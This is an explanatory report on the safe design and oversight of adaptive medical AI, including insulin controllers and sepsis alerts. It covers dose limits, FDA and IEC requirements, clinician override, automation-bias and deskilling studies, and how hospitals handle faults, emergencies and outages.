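Besides a maximum rate, the FDA lists limits on how quickly delivery can change and on the total delivered over time, including any amount that has not yet taken effect. The limit on the total matters for insulin because a rate that is safe for an hour may not be safe all night. With a cap of 2.0 units an hour, the hypothetical controller could deliver 8 units in four hours. A second limit of 7 units in any four hours would prevent that.

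The guidance also warns that automation can hide a patient's deterioration. Suppose an infection raises the wearer's insulin needs from 1.0 to 1.8 units an hour over two days. The controller keeps glucose normal by giving more insulin, so no glucose alarm sounds. The first sign of trouble may come when delivery reaches the cap. The FDA recommends showing current and past delivery to the user, with alarms if necessary. For an adaptive device, the comparison should include the wearer's original settings, because comparing current delivery only with last week's may miss a gradual rise.

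The FDA also advises makers to log mode changes, user inputs and clinicians' interventions, so that someone can later find the cause of a failure.

The guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and makers should discuss the design and testing of machine-learning algorithms with the FDA. It does recommend that the submission describe the model, its training and the data, and show that the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. It leaves open how far a model may change after installation, so a supplier that says its adaptive controller follows the guidance has not explained how the controller's learning is limited.

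### IEC 60601-1-10

The FDA recommends that makers follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop medical controllers, or use an equivalent method. The current text, the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), sets requirements for analysing and designing a controller, verifying that the device meets its specification, and validating that it meets its users' needs. It also covers instructions for use, alarms, data logging, fallback modes and the management of disturbances, such as a meal when the device controls insulin.

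The scope of IEC 60601-1-10 explicitly includes adaptive controllers and neural networks. Both also appear in the abstract of the original edition, published by IECEE, the IEC's certification scheme, as *IEC 60601-1-10:2007* (2007). The IEC warns that classical methods of validating software can be insufficient to keep risks acceptable under all clinical and physiological conditions.

The standard applies to a wide range of equipment, including heaters, ventilators and infusion pumps, and mainly governs how manufacturers develop controllers. A certificate of compliance is useful evidence that the manufacturer followed a disciplined process, but buyers still have to ask for the actual dose limits.

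### The US rule for insulin controllers

Automated insulin controllers in the United States must also meet 21 CFR 862.1356 (full text reproduced by Innolitics). The maker must provide clinical data that represent the intended users and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely. Unless the FDA accepts an alternative, the controller may take glucose readings only from sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that the agency has cleared for this kind of connection.

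Several requirements concern faults in the loop. The maker must show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with another device and when contact returns. The device must handle and log any critical event, such as a pump blockage, that occurs while contact is lost. It must also keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified range.

The rule requires the controller to store its commands and the pump's confirmations, along with malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. An investigator could use these records to check whether the system stayed within a promised dose limit. However, the rule does not require the controller to store its learned settings. Without them, the investigator may see that a dose doubled between March and May but not which estimate changed. The rule also sets no maximum dose and does not mention adaptation, so the maker has to propose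 suitable limits and the FDA has to judge them.

### SmartGuard

According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, SmartGuard's algorithms "autonomously and continually adapt to the ever-changing insulin requirements of each individual". The software adjusts background insulin to reach a user-selected glucose target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, and can also give correction doses. The user remains responsible for mealtime insulin, although a built-in calculator works out the dose.

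Some limits on Medtronic's insulin-dosing software are public. A temporary glucose target of 150 mg/dL can last up to 24 hours, and the software leaves automatic mode on its own under certain conditions. The clearance documents don't list those conditions or give a maximum rate for automatic insulin delivery, so a buyer would have to ask Medtronic for both.

A companion program, Predictive Low Glucose, stops insulin if glucose is at a low limit or likely to reach it within 30 minutes. The limit can be between 50 and 90 mg/dL. Each stop lasts 30 minutes to two hours, after which delivery resumes automatically. The two-hour maximum prevents a long period without insulin if nobody responds. According to the FDA, the program works only in manual mode, so it is not a supervisory layer for the adaptive algorithm. In automatic mode, the adaptive algorithm itself controls when insulin is suspended.

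The February 2026 clearance included a predetermined change control plan, as an earlier clearance had. The plan mainly lets Medtronic add new glucose sensors and pumps. It does not cover the daily tuning, which is part of the cleared algorithm. Before adding a sensor, the company checks it against minimum specifications, simulates its use in virtual patients and tests the combined system, with pass marks set in advance. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a modified plan that also covers software updates for moving treatment from one pump to another, according to the FDA's *Special 510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

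Virtual patients let Medtronic test many more situations than a small trial could include. The company compared them with real patients from its earlier studies, which is reasonable evidence that the virtual patients behave similarly in those conditions but weaker evidence about unusual patients. A new sensor can also subtly affect the algorithm. For example, if the sensor read 10 mg/dL too high, a controller aiming for 100 mg/dL would keep true glucose at about 90.

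Medtronic ran no new clinical studies for the submission that led the FDA to extend SmartGuard to type 2 diabetes in January 2026. It relied on trials from earlier approvals of the same algorithm, including use in type 2 diabetes. This is sensible for unchanged software, but the clearance date doesn't show how recent the clinical evidence is.

### A controller that starts from body weight

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, depends even more on learning. The FDA says it starts with only the user's body weight and needs no other dosing settings. Brusco (2023) explains that users announce a small, medium or large amount of carbohydrate at meals instead of counting grams, and the algorithm learns how they respond. According to Innolitics, if the sensor is unavailable, the user can enter fingerstick glucose readings to continue dosing for a limited time.

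This makes the device easier to use, especially for people who struggle to count carbohydrates. But two people who each weigh 70 kg may need very different amounts of insulin, and the device can't distinguish between them on the first day. Fixed limits probably matter most during this early period.

The main evidence for the iLet's clearance was a randomised trial with 440 adults and children. Innolitics lists the trial's outcome as HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months. A trial of this size can show whether average control improves, but it is too small to rule out rare failures. Even if all 440 participants had used the device, a fault that harmed one user in 1,000 would have had only a 36% chance of appearing. The real chance was lower because some participants were in the comparison group.

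Reports from ordinary use can reveal rarer problems. The FDA sent Beta Bionics a warning letter on 28 January 2026, according to Law Street Media's *Beta Bionics*. The agency has cited 107 reports of serious injuries related to low glucose and more than 500 complaints of leaking cartridges or connectors, according to EconoTimes' *Beta Bionics Faces Investor Suit as FDA Details Complaint-Handling Gaps* (2026). These counts don't show how common the problems are or how often the algorithm was at fault. A leak could in principle cause the controller to adapt by giving too much insulin, as in the invented example, but the counts are not evidence that this happened.

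The FDA cleared an iLet pump with a change control plan on 30 April 2026, about three months after the warning letter. A new clearance does not show how the company has dealt with the complaints, so a buyer should ask about that separately.

### Recalls and faults outside the algorithm

A protective feature can cause harm. Tandem Diabetes recalled certain Mobi insulin pumps because they could falsely detect a blockage, as Newsroom America (2026) reported from an FDA notice. The pump then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

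A pump can't simply restart after every blockage alarm, because a real blockage would still prevent insulin from reaching the user. The maker has to balance missed blockages against false alarms. For the invented controller, a promise to stop within five minutes of any blockage would be incomplete without a limit on false stops.

A different fault can let the pump run normally while the wearer gets too little insulin. Insulet found that some of its Omnipod pods might have a small tear in the tube just above the skin, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault*. The correction covered about 7 million pods, or roughly 8.5% of 2025 production, and about 60% of them had already been used or had expired. Insulet knew of 24 serious events linked to high glucose, and no deaths. The affected products included the Omnipod 5, which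 adjusts insulin automatically.

An algorithm that relies on the pump's record cannot directly measure such a leak. It receives only higher glucose readings than expected, which could equally come from an unannounced meal or an infection. A guarantee limited to the algorithm would exclude both the Tandem and Omnipod faults, so a buyer should ask for one that covers the whole loop, including the pump, tubing and sensor.

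### Harm within the permitted range

Fixed limits stop extreme doses, but an ordinary dose can be harmful at the wrong time. Suppose an insulin pump wearer's glucose sensor reads 80 mg/dL too high one night. True glucose is 140, but the controller receives a reading of 220 and delivers 1.8 units of insulin an hour for two and a half hours, instead of the 1.0 the wearer needs. The extra 2 units eventually lower true glucose by 100, to 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The sensor then shows 120, close to the target, so no low-glucose alarm sounds.

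Neither cap would have prevented this, because the rate stayed below 2.0 units an hour and the four-hour total was at most 6 units, below the limit of 7. A supervisory rule that stopped insulin at low glucose would also have failed if it used the same sensor. A second sensor or a fingerstick test could have revealed the error, but only if someone had a reason to check.

A mealtime insulin dose has to be much larger than an hour of background insulin, so it needs a separate limit. But if the wearer tells the system to expect a large meal and then doesn't eat it, a dose well within that limit can still cause a severe fall in glucose.

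A lower cap would prevent some of these cases. At 1.2 units an hour, the faulty sensor would have caused an excess of 0.5 units over the same period instead of 2. But the wearer who needs 3.0 units an hour during a fever would get less than half of that. No fixed cap can separate safe doses from harmful ones, because a dose that is harmful one night can be too small the next.

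## Clinician override and learning from it

A person sometimes has to step in when the built-in limits don't prevent harm. An override is a clinician's act that replaces, stops or rejects what a system recommends or does, but with a device worn at home, the wearer often has to do this instead. Suppose the wearer with the faulty sensor wakes up shaky, tests a drop of blood and finds a glucose of 60 mg/dL, while the sensor still shows 140. The wearer has to stop the automatic insulin.

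### What a working override needs

The person using the system needs the authority to override it alone. If a nurse can dismiss a sepsis alert only after a doctor countersigns, the nurse can't override the system, and the doctor may be busy in theatre. The person also needs enough time and information to decide. The wearer above, for example, needs to know how much insulin is still active, in case they need sugar as well.

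An override should take one clear action that stays in the same place on the screen after every update and works immediately. In its guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends that a device in fallback mode not impede the user's ability to take over treatment safely.

An override should also last until someone releases it. With an insulin pump, however, a wearer who stops all delivery and falls asleep could be without insulin until morning. The maker can have the pump resume delivery at a preset background rate after a set time, but keep the algorithm disconnected until the wearer or a clinician reconnects it.

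The system should record what it recommended, what the clinician did instead, the time and the software version. A reason is useful too, if the clinician can give it with one tap.

### Rejecting, changing, pausing and switching off

| Act | Sepsis alert | Insulin controller | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting advice | A nurse dismisses one alert | The wearer declines a suggested mealtime dose | The system keeps running and may advise again |
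| Changing a setting | The hospital raises the alert threshold | A clinician lowers the fixed cap | The system runs with the new value |
| Pausing automation | A doctor mutes alerts for one patient during surgery | The wearer suspends automatic dosing for a bike ride | Automation returns when someone releases the pause |
| Switching off | The hospital withdraws the alert | The wearer goes back to injections | Nothing happens until someone restarts the system |

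A button marked only "stop" leaves the user guessing whether it stops all insulin or only automatic dosing. A wearer with low glucose wants to stop all insulin, while a wearer who distrusts the sensor wants to stop automatic dosing but keep the background insulin.

The adaptive part should also treat rejecting a dose differently from pausing for a bike ride. A rejection is evidence about that dose, though it may be mistaken, while a pause for a ride is no evidence that the earlier doses were wrong.

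### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Human oversight will be a legal duty for many AI devices in the EU once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to them in August 2028. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker can build them into the system, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or both.

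As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

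The first of these is harder to satisfy for an adaptive system, since its limitations can change with each release. The last requires a safe state, which for the insulin controller would usually be a preset rate rather than a complete stop. Article 14 sets no minimum reaction time and has no rule on how long an override lasts or what the system may learn from it, so a buyer has to settle these points with the supplier. The article's requirement that two people separately verify certain results applies only to remote biometric identification.

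The duty on automation bias is also modest. The maker has to enable people to remain aware of the bias, but people who know about it can still follow bad advice. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

### What the adaptive part should do during an override

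While a person is in control, the algorithm should either stop learning or label the data from that period so it can treat them differently. Suppose the wearer pauses automatic dosing, injects 1 unit and goes for a bike ride. Glucose falls by 90 mg/dL, 50 because of the insulin and 40 because of the exercise. If the algorithm attributes the whole fall to insulin, it will estimate that 1 unit lowers glucose by 90 mg/dL. If glucose later reads 210 and the target is 110, the algorithm will give about 1.1 units instead of the 2 the wearer needs.

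Some controllers also add up past errors, so that a small but persistent gap from the target eventually produces a larger dose. If the sum keeps growing while the controller is disconnected, a fault called windup, the dose can be too high when the controller returns. Suppose the controller adds 0.2 units an hour to its rate for every hour that glucose stays 100 mg/dL above target. A nurse pauses it for a five-hour procedure, glucose stays 100 too high throughout, and the nurse then corrects it by injection. When the controller returns, glucose is on target and the wearer needs 1.0 unit an hour, but the accumulated error raises the rate to 2.0. One hour at that rate delivers an extra unit, enough to take glucose from 110 to 60. The fixed cap of 2.0 doesn't prevent this because the rate never exceeds it. The controller should freeze the sum during the pause or clear it before returning.

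Returning to automatic control can cause a jump in dose. If the wearer has been on a manual rate of 0.6 units an hour and the algorithm calculates 1.6, the controller can start at 0.6 and raise the rate by 0.2 every 15 minutes, reaching 1.6 after 75 minutes. It should apply reductions at once, because a gradual reduction could prolong an overdose. The FDA similarly recommends that switching between control algorithms, in devices that have several, should not adversely affect treatment.

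The algorithm may also gradually return to an action the clinician rejected. Suppose a clinician finds that the controller gives too much insulin at night, and raises its estimate of how far each unit of insulin lowers glucose from 40 to 50 mg/dL. If the software may still adjust this setting by 5% a week, it can return to 40 in five weeks without breaking any limit. The clinician's value should therefore stay fixed until a clinician releases it. The clinician could be wrong, so the controller should be able to propose a change and show the readings that support it.

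After a nurse overrides a sepsis alert, a reasonable rule is to alert again only when there is new information, such as a higher lactate result. Muting the alert for hours is no better than repeating it until the nurse accepts it, as the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues showed.

### Learning from overrides

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 recommendations, clinicians override 300, and expert reviewers find that 180 of the overrides were right and 120 were mistaken. A model trained to copy clinicians learns the 120 mistakes along with the 180 corrections, while a model that ignores overrides misses the corrections.

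The 700 accepted recommendations matter too. Suppose 70 of them were wrong and nobody noticed. If the expert reviewers are always right, the possible sources of training answers compare like this:

| Source of the answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own recommendations | 750 | 250 |
| The clinicians' final decisions | 810 | 190 |
| Final decisions, with experts correcting the 300 overrides | 930 | 70 |
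| Expert review of all 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Copying clinicians improves the model here only because more than half of the overrides were right. Without a review, the supplier can't know whether most overrides were right. Copying also makes clinicians override the new model less often, because its outputs match their judgments even where they are wrong, so a falling override rate would look like progress.

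Expert review gives the best answers but takes a lot of time. If two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every override, 300 overrides take 100 hours. A random sample of 60 takes 20 hours and estimates the share of right overrides to within about 12 percentage points, which is enough for monitoring but provides few training cases. The reviewers should not know whether an answer came from the system or the clinician. They should also check some accepted recommendations, because otherwise nobody will find the 70 hidden errors.

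Labeling clinicians' decisions by patient outcome is cheaper. If a doctor rejects a sepsis alert, gives no treatment and the patient develops sepsis, the override was probably wrong. An accepted alert is harder to judge because treatment may have prevented sepsis. Outcomes can also mislead when a clinician had a good reason for an override that the model can't take into account, such as a patient's decision to refuse intensive treatment.

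The most cautious option is to use overrides only for monitoring. If the override rate rises from 30% to 45% after an update, the hospital should investigate, even before anyone knows whether the overrides were correct. This option keeps clinicians' mistakes out of the training data, but it also leaves out the 180 corrections. For the sepsis alert, it is probably best to monitor all overrides, have experts review a sample, and add only reviewed cases to the training data. The retrained model would then go through the same tests as any other update.

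The insulin controller has no built-in expert reviewer. If its wearer reduces the suggested dinner dose on 15 of 20 evenings, the setting may be too strong, or the wearer may fear low glucose overnight. The device should report the pattern to a clinician instead of adjusting itself.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Suppliers can answer doubts about a changing model by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. This protects patients only if the clinician notices when the model is wrong.

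A randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested how errors in AI suggestions affect diagnostic reasoning. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

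The average probably understates the effect of reading a wrong suggestion. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. And according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. But advice that is wrong half the time is much worse than a hospital would accept, and the cases were fictitious. The trial also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that training is useless.

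It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a single-author review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced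 readers.

A missing alert can mislead clinicians too. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, also described by Sánchez, median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it is directly relevant to the sepsis alert, which misses 40 patients a month. If nurses take the absence of an alert as reassurance, the hospital may find fewer of those 40 than it did before it bought the software.

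The best evidence for keeping a clinician in the loop comes from a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity stayed at 98.5%. A smaller trial tested 50 physicians on open-ended diagnosis. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good advice, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little.

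Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easily a clinician can check the output. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis is untested, but it fits both trials. If it is right, sepsis alerts would also be hard for people to check, because a nurse can't confirm early sepsis from one number.

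Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. A hospital may therefore reduce this deference by asking doctors to record a first impression before showing them the score, though this would be unwise if it delayed an urgent alert. Explanations are less dependable, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

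Warnings improved physicians' scores in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because it saw both kinds of warning, their separate effects are unknown. A green light on a wrong suggestion could make automation bias worse, and the supplier of an adaptive system would have to remeasure the stated accuracy after every update.

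A supplier that relies on clinicians to catch errors should therefore test whether they do. It could put known errors into simulated cases, at a realistic rate, and report how many the clinicians correct.

### Override rates and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when staff respond less to alerts because so many are false. The first widely used version of the Epic sepsis model created the conditions for alert fatigue. Sánchez cites an independent study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. These figures describe the burden on staff but don't show how staff responded.

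Clinicians can have a high override rate without being fatigued. The invented sepsis alert produces 540 alerts a month, of which 380 are false, so clinicians who judged every alert correctly would override 70% of them. Suppose two hospitals have these numbers, and each overrides 378 alerts. At the first, staff judge well and override 370 false alerts and 8 true ones. At the second, tired staff choose at random and override 266 false alerts and 112 true ones.

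Both hospitals have an override rate of 70%. Staff act on an alert for 152 of the 200 sepsis patients at the first hospital, but for only 48 at the second. The supplier can keep its promise of 80% sensitivity at both. A hospital therefore needs to know how often staff override true alerts, as well as the overall override rate.

Sánchez proposes override rates and audits of how clinicians perform without AI as possible safety indicators, but notes that neither has been validated prospectively. A very low override rate can also be a warning. If staff at the hypothetical hospital accepted nearly every alert, they would treat hundreds of patients a month who don't have sepsis.

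### Loss of skill

An override also requires someone who can do the task without the system. The FDA lists skill degradation among the risks of automation, meaning that users who leave decisions to a device can lose the ability to make them.

The main clinical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that began using AI to help doctors find polyps. The AI was switched on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

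Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4% of unaided colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. This was a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. But the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

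The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the change. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The reasons for referral also differed and were unknown for more than a third of patients. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation or an existing trend could explain the result, and that three months is too short to show a lasting loss of skill.

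In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining, because the AI took over spotting polyps. The letter calls this skill reallocation and argues that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. It recommends scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

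In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating. They also point out that if exposure to AI weakens unaided performance, it could worsen results in the control groups of randomised trials and make AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain in detection of 8.1 points across 20 trials. If every control group had lost six points in this way, the real gain would be about two. That is an extreme case, but the possibility of such a bias is a good reason for a hospital to measure unaided performance before it installs a system.

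### How updates affect trust

Users learn where a system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose the sepsis alert misses 40 of 200 cases a month, mostly in patients on chemotherapy. Nurses know this, watch those patients closely and find 30 of the 40 themselves, so only 10 go undetected.

The supplier then releases a version that misses 34 cases. Sixteen are of the familiar kind, and nurses still find 12 of them. The other 18 are older patients whose heart medicine keeps their pulse low, and nurses find only six of these because the old version detected sepsis well in such patients. In total, the alert and nurses now miss 16 cases. The alert's sensitivity has risen from 80% to 83%, but the share of sepsis cases that the alert and nurses find together has fallen from 95% to 92%.

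This update would pass an ordinary test of the model. The combined result may improve as nurses learn the new pattern, but if each nurse sees two sepsis patients a month, they have only about six cases to learn from before the next quarterly release. A run of correct alerts just after the update could also build trust before anyone has seen the new errors, much as the first ten suggestions did in the mammography experiment.

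Suppliers can reduce the problem by releasing updates less often and by limiting new errors as well as total errors. A supplier that runs the old and new versions on the same patients already has a list of cases that only the old version caught. It can look for patterns in that list and tell staff, for example, to watch patients on heart medicine more closely. A hospital should ask for this information with every release, because a nurse can't use an overall accuracy figure to decide which patients to check.

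The insulin controller changes without dated releases, so the wearer has no obvious moment to reconsider how far to trust it. The device could alert the wearer whenever a learned setting has moved more than 10% from its value at the last clinic visit. The wearer could then check glucose by fingerstick more often for a few days.

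## Emergencies and loss of service

An emergency may leave staff without a working system for the next patient, whereas overriding a single sepsis alert does not. A patient may be in a condition the system was never built for, the system may have become dangerous, or a network, records system or cloud service may have failed. Staff need a different response to each, since rolling back a model, for example, won't repair a network.

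### A patient outside the stated conditions

Suppose a car hits the wearer of the invented insulin controller, who needs emergency surgery. The controller is working as designed, but blood loss can make its glucose sensor unreliable, and a serious injury raises insulin needs. Once the team has dealt with immediate threats to life, it should:

1. stop automatic dosing
2. measure glucose in a blood sample
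3. give insulin another way, because a person with type 1 diabetes can't go long without it
4. record when the pump stopped and how much insulin was still active.

Any clinician or paramedic treating the patient should be able to stop automatic dosing without entering a password or calling the manufacturer. The device can't recognise every emergency, since a broken leg, for example, doesn't show up in glucose readings. It must still enforce its dose limits, leave automatic mode if the readings become implausible, and show how much insulin is still active to anyone who picks it up.

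Automation can be worth keeping on during an emergency. The FDA notes that closed-loop devices can reduce cognitive overload, including during emergency response and patient surges. After a bus crash, a ventilator that adjusts oxygen automatically could free staff for other work, if the injured resemble the patients its maker tested it on. The sepsis alert would be less useful, because injuries, like sepsis, cause a fast pulse and rapid breathing. The nurse in charge could mute it for the crash victims and leave it on for everyone else.

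### A dangerous fault

If a device may be harming a patient, staff should take over the treatment, stop the device, and keep it and its logs for investigation. They should then quickly find out who else is using the same version. The person at the bedside may stop one device without permission. Switching off a sepsis alert for a whole hospital affects many more patients, so a named manager on duty should decide, and must be able to do so at night without waiting for a committee or the supplier.

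The system must leave automatic operation when it detects a dangerous fault, sound an alarm and save its logs. It can't respond this way if it doesn't detect the fault because its output is wrong but plausible. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes allegations of such errors in TruDi, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In about three years before TruDi's maker added AI, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location. The reports are unconfirmed and can't establish the cause, and the current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury.

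Reuters cites a research letter that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. A recall is often a correction rather than an emergency withdrawal, but serious problems can appear early, so a hospital should be able to shut a system down from the first day of use. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some hospital IT leaders now design a shutdown mechanism before launch.

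A hospital may also need to block a tool that has no clinical fault. A US healthcare organisation cut off access to a decision-support tool after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). The hospital should be able to cut off access itself, because it may need to act before the supplier responds.

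### An outage

In an outage, staff should tell the wards, start the manual procedure, keep a list of affected patients and only then look for the cause. A ward nurse should be free to start manual screening without waiting for IT to confirm the outage.

Staff may not notice that an alert system has stopped working. The invented sepsis alert produces 540 alerts a month, or 0.75 an hour. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, 47% of hours will have none even when the software is working. Any given six-hour period has only about a 1% chance of passing without an alert, so a silence that long would suggest a failure, but six hours is too long to wait to detect one. The system should send a regular signal that it is running, and the ward's screens should show a warning when the signal stops. They should also show the age of each score, so that staff don't mistake an old score for a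 current one.

Devices that deliver treatment should keep working without a network. The insulin controller can run its algorithm on the pump and send its records later. In case the sepsis alert is unavailable, each ward needs printed screening forms, a recent patient list and a phone number that doesn't depend on the hospital network.

### Safe states for different devices

| System | If it stops suddenly | Usually a safer state |
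|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Treatment continues, but staff may miss new cases | Hide the scores, show a warning and screen by hand |
| Insulin controller | Glucose can become dangerously high within hours | Preset background rate, or no insulin while glucose is low |
| Ventilator | A patient who can't breathe unaided may die within minutes | Keep ventilating at fixed settings, with a hand-operated bag ready |
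| Surgical navigation | The surgeon loses the display | Blank the display and tell the surgeon why |

A ventilator's safe state has to keep the patient breathing even if the adaptive part fails completely. In surgical navigation, showing no location is safer than showing a wrong one. The safe state can also vary with the patient. For example, stopping insulin is sensible when a patient's glucose is 50 mg/dL but dangerous at 300 mg/dL. The FDA also says that safe mitigations differ between patient populations, environments and clinical workflows.

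A maker should therefore justify its choice of safe state for each fault. The FDA also suggests using clinical studies to collect data on how users respond when faults occur and devices enter fallback modes, because a laboratory test may not predict how a tired nurse will respond.

### Alarm priority

IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment. It bases an alarm's priority on how serious the harm could be if nobody responds and how soon it could develop.

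| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

"Immediate" harm can develop too quickly for someone to correct the problem by hand, while "prompt" harm usually leaves enough time to do so. High-priority alarms have a flashing red light, and medium-priority alarms have a flashing yellow one. The standard also covers alarm sounds and ways to silence them.

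A disconnected ventilator needs a high-priority alarm. If 30 insulin pumps lose their network connection but keep working, 30 loud alarms would distract staff from patients in danger, so low priority is more suitable. The standard probably doesn't cover a sepsis alert that runs purely as software, but a hospital can use the same reasoning. Missed sepsis can kill, usually over hours, so a failure of the alert system would be at least medium priority.

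The FDA recommends that makers of closed-loop devices test their alarms using this standard or an equivalent method. It counts an alert intended to control a risk as an alarm condition, so a maker can't avoid the tests by calling the alert a notification.

### Access in an emergency

Ordinary access controls can keep out people who need to help in an emergency. Many hospitals use "break-glass" access, which lets staff open a restricted record immediately, logs who did so and prompts a later review. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic patient information in an emergency.

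For the insulin controller, emergency access should let any clinician stop dosing and read the recent history. Raising the fixed cap is riskier and should still require a clinician with the right authority. Neither kind of access should depend on a login server, because the server may be down too. The hospital can keep a few emergency accounts that work offline and change their passwords after each use.

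### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at once. Affected computers crashed, and staff had to repair each one by hand.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) estimated how the outage affected US hospitals that use Epic's records system. They repeatedly probed the hospitals' internet-facing systems for about a month around the outage and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. They judged 239 of 1,098 disrupted services to be patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, imaging and staff access to records. In the scans of internet addresses, 58% of disruptions ended within six hours, but 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

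CrowdStrike called the analysis "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). The company objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether they ran its software or whether the failed responses were real downtime. This is a fair criticism of the hospital count, and Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they had no confirmation from clinicians. But their scans of the connections hospitals use to share patient records found 128 failures that day, up from a previous average of six a day, and that increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

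Other evidence confirms that hospitals had problems during the outage. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Tips for covering the aftermath of the CrowdStrike outage* reports that CommonSpirit Health cancelled some appointments and that the laboratory company Labcorp said the outage affected its ability to deliver results. If results are delayed, the sepsis alert could be running normally and still have no lactate values to score.

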